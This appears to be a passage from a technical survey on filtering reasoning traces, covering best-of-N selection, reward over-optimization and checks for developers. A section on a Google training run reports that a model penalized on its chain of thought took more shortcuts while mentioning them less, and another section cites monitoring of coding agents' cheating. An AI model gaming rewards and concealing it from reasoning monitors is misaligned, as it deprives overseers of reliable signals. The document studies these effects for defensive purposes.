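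Even keeping only traces with correct answers matters less than one would expect. Yu, Liang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 48,000 traces for 3,000 problems, then trained student models on either the 22,222 correct traces or the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained model. They also improved on problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organize long reasoning, which they can still learn from a trace with one arithmetic error.

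They also added wrong traces to small sets of correct ones. With 512 correct traces, adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Adding wrong traces also meant more training, so the result supports using them when correct traces are scarce, but not preferring them to correct ones.

In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), student models trained on unfiltered traces did better than those trained only on traces with correct answers, though the paper also cites a study by Lippmann and Yang (2025) in which training on correct traces worked better. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces written by a model can train a student better than correct solutions written by people, even when the traces have wrong final answers. It attributes this to the model's text being closer to what the student would write itself.

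Filtering traces by reasoning style can help even when every answer is right. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so problems. Student models trained on the gpt-oss traces scored 4.8 to 21.0 points higher on average than those trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces. The DeepSeek-R1 traces often branched to a new idea without following the last one through, and students trained on them did the same. Removing the DeepSeek-R1 traces with the most frequent branching raised the accuracy of students trained on the rest by an average of 3.6 points on five tests.

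These results come from imitation, where the student is trained to copy every trace it is given. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which traces the policy learns to copy and which it learns to avoid, so mislabelling a wrong trace as correct does more direct harm. For imitation, a developer can test whether a filter helps by training one student on the filtered set and another on a random sample of the same size. Matching the sizes separates the effect of choosing traces from the effect of having fewer.

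## How filters fail under selection and training pressure

Developers usually measure a filter's error rates on ordinary traces. They then use the filter to pick the highest-scoring trace out of many, or to decide what the policy learns from. Both uses favour traces that the score overrates, so a filter can make more errors in use than in testing.

### Why the top score is usually too high

A trace that ranks first out of 64 usually does so partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

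Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true quality behind a score, which in this case is

E[quality | score] = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, half of every score is noise on average.

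| Traces | Average top score | True quality of that trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With this kind of noise, the score overstates the winner's quality by more and more as N grows, but the true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues point out that if true quality falls, either the noise has a different shape or something else has gone wrong.

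Best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows only if the scorer's errors are concentrated at the very top of the score range. For example, suppose a policy writes a correct trace 40% of the time and an ordinary mistake 59.5% of the time. The remaining 0.5% of traces contain a kind of mistake that the scorer rates above any correct solution. The scorer ranks every correct trace above every ordinary mistake. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N traces include a correct one and none of the highly rated mistakes, which has probability 0.995^N − 0.595^N.

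| Traces | Accuracy of best-of-N |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 512 | 8% |

With this score, accuracy falls towards zero as attempts increase, whereas under the fixed ceiling on resampling it levels off. The usual ranking test would not reveal this failure, because the score has an AUROC of 0.992.

### How far best-of-N moves from the policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection shifts the policy's output. It is the average, over selected traces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one. If no two traces tie, the winner's position u in the policy's score range, from 0 to 1, has density N·u^(N−1). The average of ln u under that density is −1/N, so

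KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for N = 512 it is 5.2. Gao and colleagues used the formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. At temperature zero, for instance, all 64 traces are identical, so selection changes nothing and the true value is zero.

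Best-of-N can make an individual trace up to N times as likely, even though the distance grows only with the logarithm of N. In the example above, the policy writes the favoured mistake once in 200 traces, but best-of-64 returns it 27% of the time.

### Reward over-optimization

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this decline. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, used those to select responses to general instructions, and scored the winners with the large model. The true score first rose and then fell, following

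true score = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = α/2β. If that is 2, for example, the best N is about 150. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true score and reduced over-optimization. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

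True quality can change direction more than once as N grows. This contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, which states that quality changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality. Suppose the traces in the bottom half of the score range are correct, along with those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and all others are wrong. Accuracy is then 59% at N = 1, 37% at N = 4, 71% at N = 25 and 37% again at N = 100. The theorem does hold when average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is probably common. Khalaf and colleagues call over-optimization inevitable, but even under their theorem, quality can keep improving as N grows.

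The clearest evidence for reasoning problems comes from the experiment by Yu, Wu and Block described earlier. As N increased from its best value to 512, accuracy fell by about eight points on GSM8K and almost to zero on BIG-Bench Hard. The experiment used a small policy that produced short solutions.

### Remedies for best-of-N

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller N. On GSM8K, stopping at the best N would have recovered about 8 of the 10 points that the familiarity penalty recovered at N = 512, and would have saved compute. Finding the best N requires some traces of known quality. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, requires one set of traces with both learned and true scores, and calculates the N beyond which increasing N stops helping.

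Another remedy is to lower the scores of unfamiliar traces. Yu, Wu and Block measured accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 while varying the weight of their penalty relative to the reward.

| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% |
| 1 (reward ignored) | 79.8% |

A light penalty barely helped. The paper describes accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, but its main results show accuracy peaking at 82.6% and ending at 81.1%, so some over-optimization remained. The network that measures familiarity can also be too capable. The versions that reproduced the reward model's hidden states most accurately gave 78.4–80.2% accuracy at the largest N, while simpler versions gave 81.3–82.2%. Yu, Wu and Block explain that a network that also reproduces unfamiliar text well can no longer identify it as unfamiliar.

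*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead uses a form of rejection sampling to limit how far the distribution of selected traces can differ from the policy's. Yu, Wu and Block say this method has strong guarantees, including that drawing more samples doesn't make the results worse. But they consider it too cautious, because it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

Softened selection picks trace i with probability proportional to exp(λ × score_i). At λ = 0 every trace is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. In the example, the favoured mistake scores 1.0, correct traces score 0.9 and ordinary mistakes score 0.2.

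| λ, with 64 traces | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 73% |

At λ = 10, one overrated wrong trace competes with about 25 correct traces that score nearly as high. Weighted voting protects against a single overrated trace in the same way, provided the correct traces agree on an answer. Khalaf and colleagues tested softened selection on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a score they had deliberately reversed for the top 5%. From about N = 50 onwards, the best λ gave 10% higher true reward than best-of-N. This gain depended heavily on the choice of λ, which they made knowing the true rewards.

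### New policies and longer traces

Developers often keep using the same scorer after the policy has improved. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of correct traces, 5% of obviously wrong ones and 50% of subtly wrong ones, and a new policy makes fewer obvious mistakes.

| Out of 1,000 traces | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 400 | 700 |
| Obviously wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Subtly wrong | 200 | 200 |
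| Share of wrong traces accepted | 20% | 35% |
| Selective accuracy | 75% | 86% |

The filter treats each kind of trace as before, yet its false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 35%. The developer may not notice because selective accuracy has also risen. Selective accuracy would have reached 91% if the filter still accepted only 20% of wrong traces. This may partly explain why Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed tests more often.

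The new policy can also cause false rejections. If it has become better at correcting mistakes, a value model trained on the old policy's completions will underrate prefixes that contain them. Any statistical guarantee on the threshold also no longer holds until the developer recalibrates the threshold.

Remedies can also become less reliable on data unlike their training data. Yu, Wu and Block trained their familiarity network only on GSM8K, then used it on other tests. Accuracy with the combined score fell from its peak by 1.5 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on the harder MATH-500 and 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, which is mostly not mathematics.

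There is less direct evidence about longer traces. If a scorer's training traces stopped at 4,000 tokens, its scores at 20,000 tokens are extrapolations. In Dong and colleagues' tests, stopping rules broke their limits mostly on tasks with longer traces. Selection can make the problem worse if the scorer gives longer traces higher scores. Yu, Wu and Block note that a larger N gives the reward model more elaborate responses to choose from, and that the model can score responses highly for being wordy rather than good.

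### Training on what passes

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. Training on filtered traces makes the policy write more of whatever the filter accepts, including the mistakes it accepts.

In the simplest model, each round of filtering and training multiplies each kind of trace's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. As an example, we can apply this model to the policy from the best-of-N example, with a filter that accepts 90% of correct traces, 20% of ordinary mistakes and all favoured mistakes.

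| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Favoured mistakes | Share that passes the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 59.5% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 1 | 74% | 25% | 1.0% | 73% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 97% | 0% | 3.5% | 90% |
| 30 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 92% |

Accuracy peaks after five rounds and then declines, while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would miss the decline. Real training doesn't reproduce the shares this exactly. The danger is greatest when the learned score is the only test, because an answer checker would remove any trace in which a favoured mistake leads to a wrong answer.

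Reinforcement learning repeats the selection at every update. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-N it grows with the logarithm of N. Penalizing the divergence had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not raise the true score at a given divergence. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

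### Google's accidental penalty

A scorer that reads the reasoning can also change what a policy writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

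Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

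If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801, so the 61% drop would mostly reflect briefer or vaguer mentions. Either way, anyone relying on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end.

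This was a penalty, which pushes the policy away from certain text. A filter that leaves rejected traces out of training only withholds reinforcement, but the effect of judging the reasoning instead of the behaviour carries over. Suppose a filter rejects 78% of the traces that discuss their shortcut and none of those that take one silently. Among the shortcuts that remain, the silent share rises from 11.2% to 36.4% in a single pass, before any training. The filter has the benefit of removing 69% of all the shortcuts, but training on the remaining traces then favours silent shortcuts. A filter that only picks an answer to return has no such effect on the policy.

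The amount of pressure probably matters. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a language model that reads coding agents' reasoning can catch far more cheating than one that sees only their actions and outputs. Adding this monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but the paper limits that result to light optimization.

### Evidence from frozen scorers

Training against a learned score doesn't always make the score unreliable. To check whether the policy had learned to evade ProFIL's frozen probe, Parekh and Goyal made new labels for LiveCodeBench traces from before, during and after training. The probe separated traces with and without theater perfectly each time (AUROC 1.000). A new probe trained on the updated policy also measured a fall in theater, from 29.0% to 6.9%, close to the original probe's result.

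These results are evidence against evasion. However, the perfect AUROC is higher than the 0.928 the probe reached in its original test, so the new examples may have been fewer or easier.

Because ProFIL's probe reads the activations of a frozen copy, the policy can lower its score only by changing its text, not its own internal representations. But Gao and colleagues' reward models were also fixed, and selection and training still over-optimized them. ProFIL's better result may be due more to the answer checker, which still decided which traces earned a reward, and to the short training run of three passes over 920 problems, than to the frozen probe.

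### Checks for someone running a filter

The most direct test for over-optimization is to compare the filter's scores with an independent judge's ratings. The judge can be an answer checker on a subset of problems, a group of people, or a model that played no part in selection or training. If the filter's scores keep rising while the judge's ratings stall or fall, the extra selection is picking traces that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the wrong programs in their study if they had used the same tests to filter and evaluate programs.

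New labels for traces that score near the threshold show whether it is still in the right place. If scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, about half of the traces that score between 0.45 and 0.55 should be correct. With 100 labels, the standard error is five percentage points, so finding 70 correct traces would mean that the filter has become too strict. Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, so the winning traces are the ones to label. In the earlier example, about 27 of 100 best-of-64 winners would contain the favoured mistake, compared with an average of about 0.5 in 100 random traces.

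Checking a random sample of rejected traces shows how many correct traces the filter discards. If 40% of traces are correct, a filter that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones rejects 520 of every 1,000 traces, including 40 correct ones. A sample of 200 rejected traces should then contain about 15 correct ones. If it contains 40, the filter is probably losing more than a fifth of all correct traces instead of a tenth. The sample can also show whether the losses come mainly from hard problems or from one solution method. If the filter rejects prefixes, the policy has to finish those traces before they can be checked.

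After each policy update, the developer can score new traces for the same problems and compare their scores and lengths with the previous version's. A shift means the old calibration may no longer apply, but it doesn't show why. If the average score rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and accuracy on problems with known answers rises too, the policy has probably improved. If accuracy stays the same, the policy has probably learned to produce traces that pass the filter. Rescoring an archive of old traces shows whether the scorer has changed.

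The developer should set a stopping rule before the run, based on the independent judge's results. With 500 test problems and accuracy near 80%, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a fall of five points from the best result is a reasonable signal to stop. That rule would have caught the decline on GSM8K. In best-of-N, if quality has a single peak across the score range, then once quality has really fallen after a rise, a larger N will only lower it further. In training, the developer can return to the best saved version of the policy. The test problems must stay out of both training and filter design, because a developer who keeps choosing filters by their results on one test set is also selecting on that set's errors.
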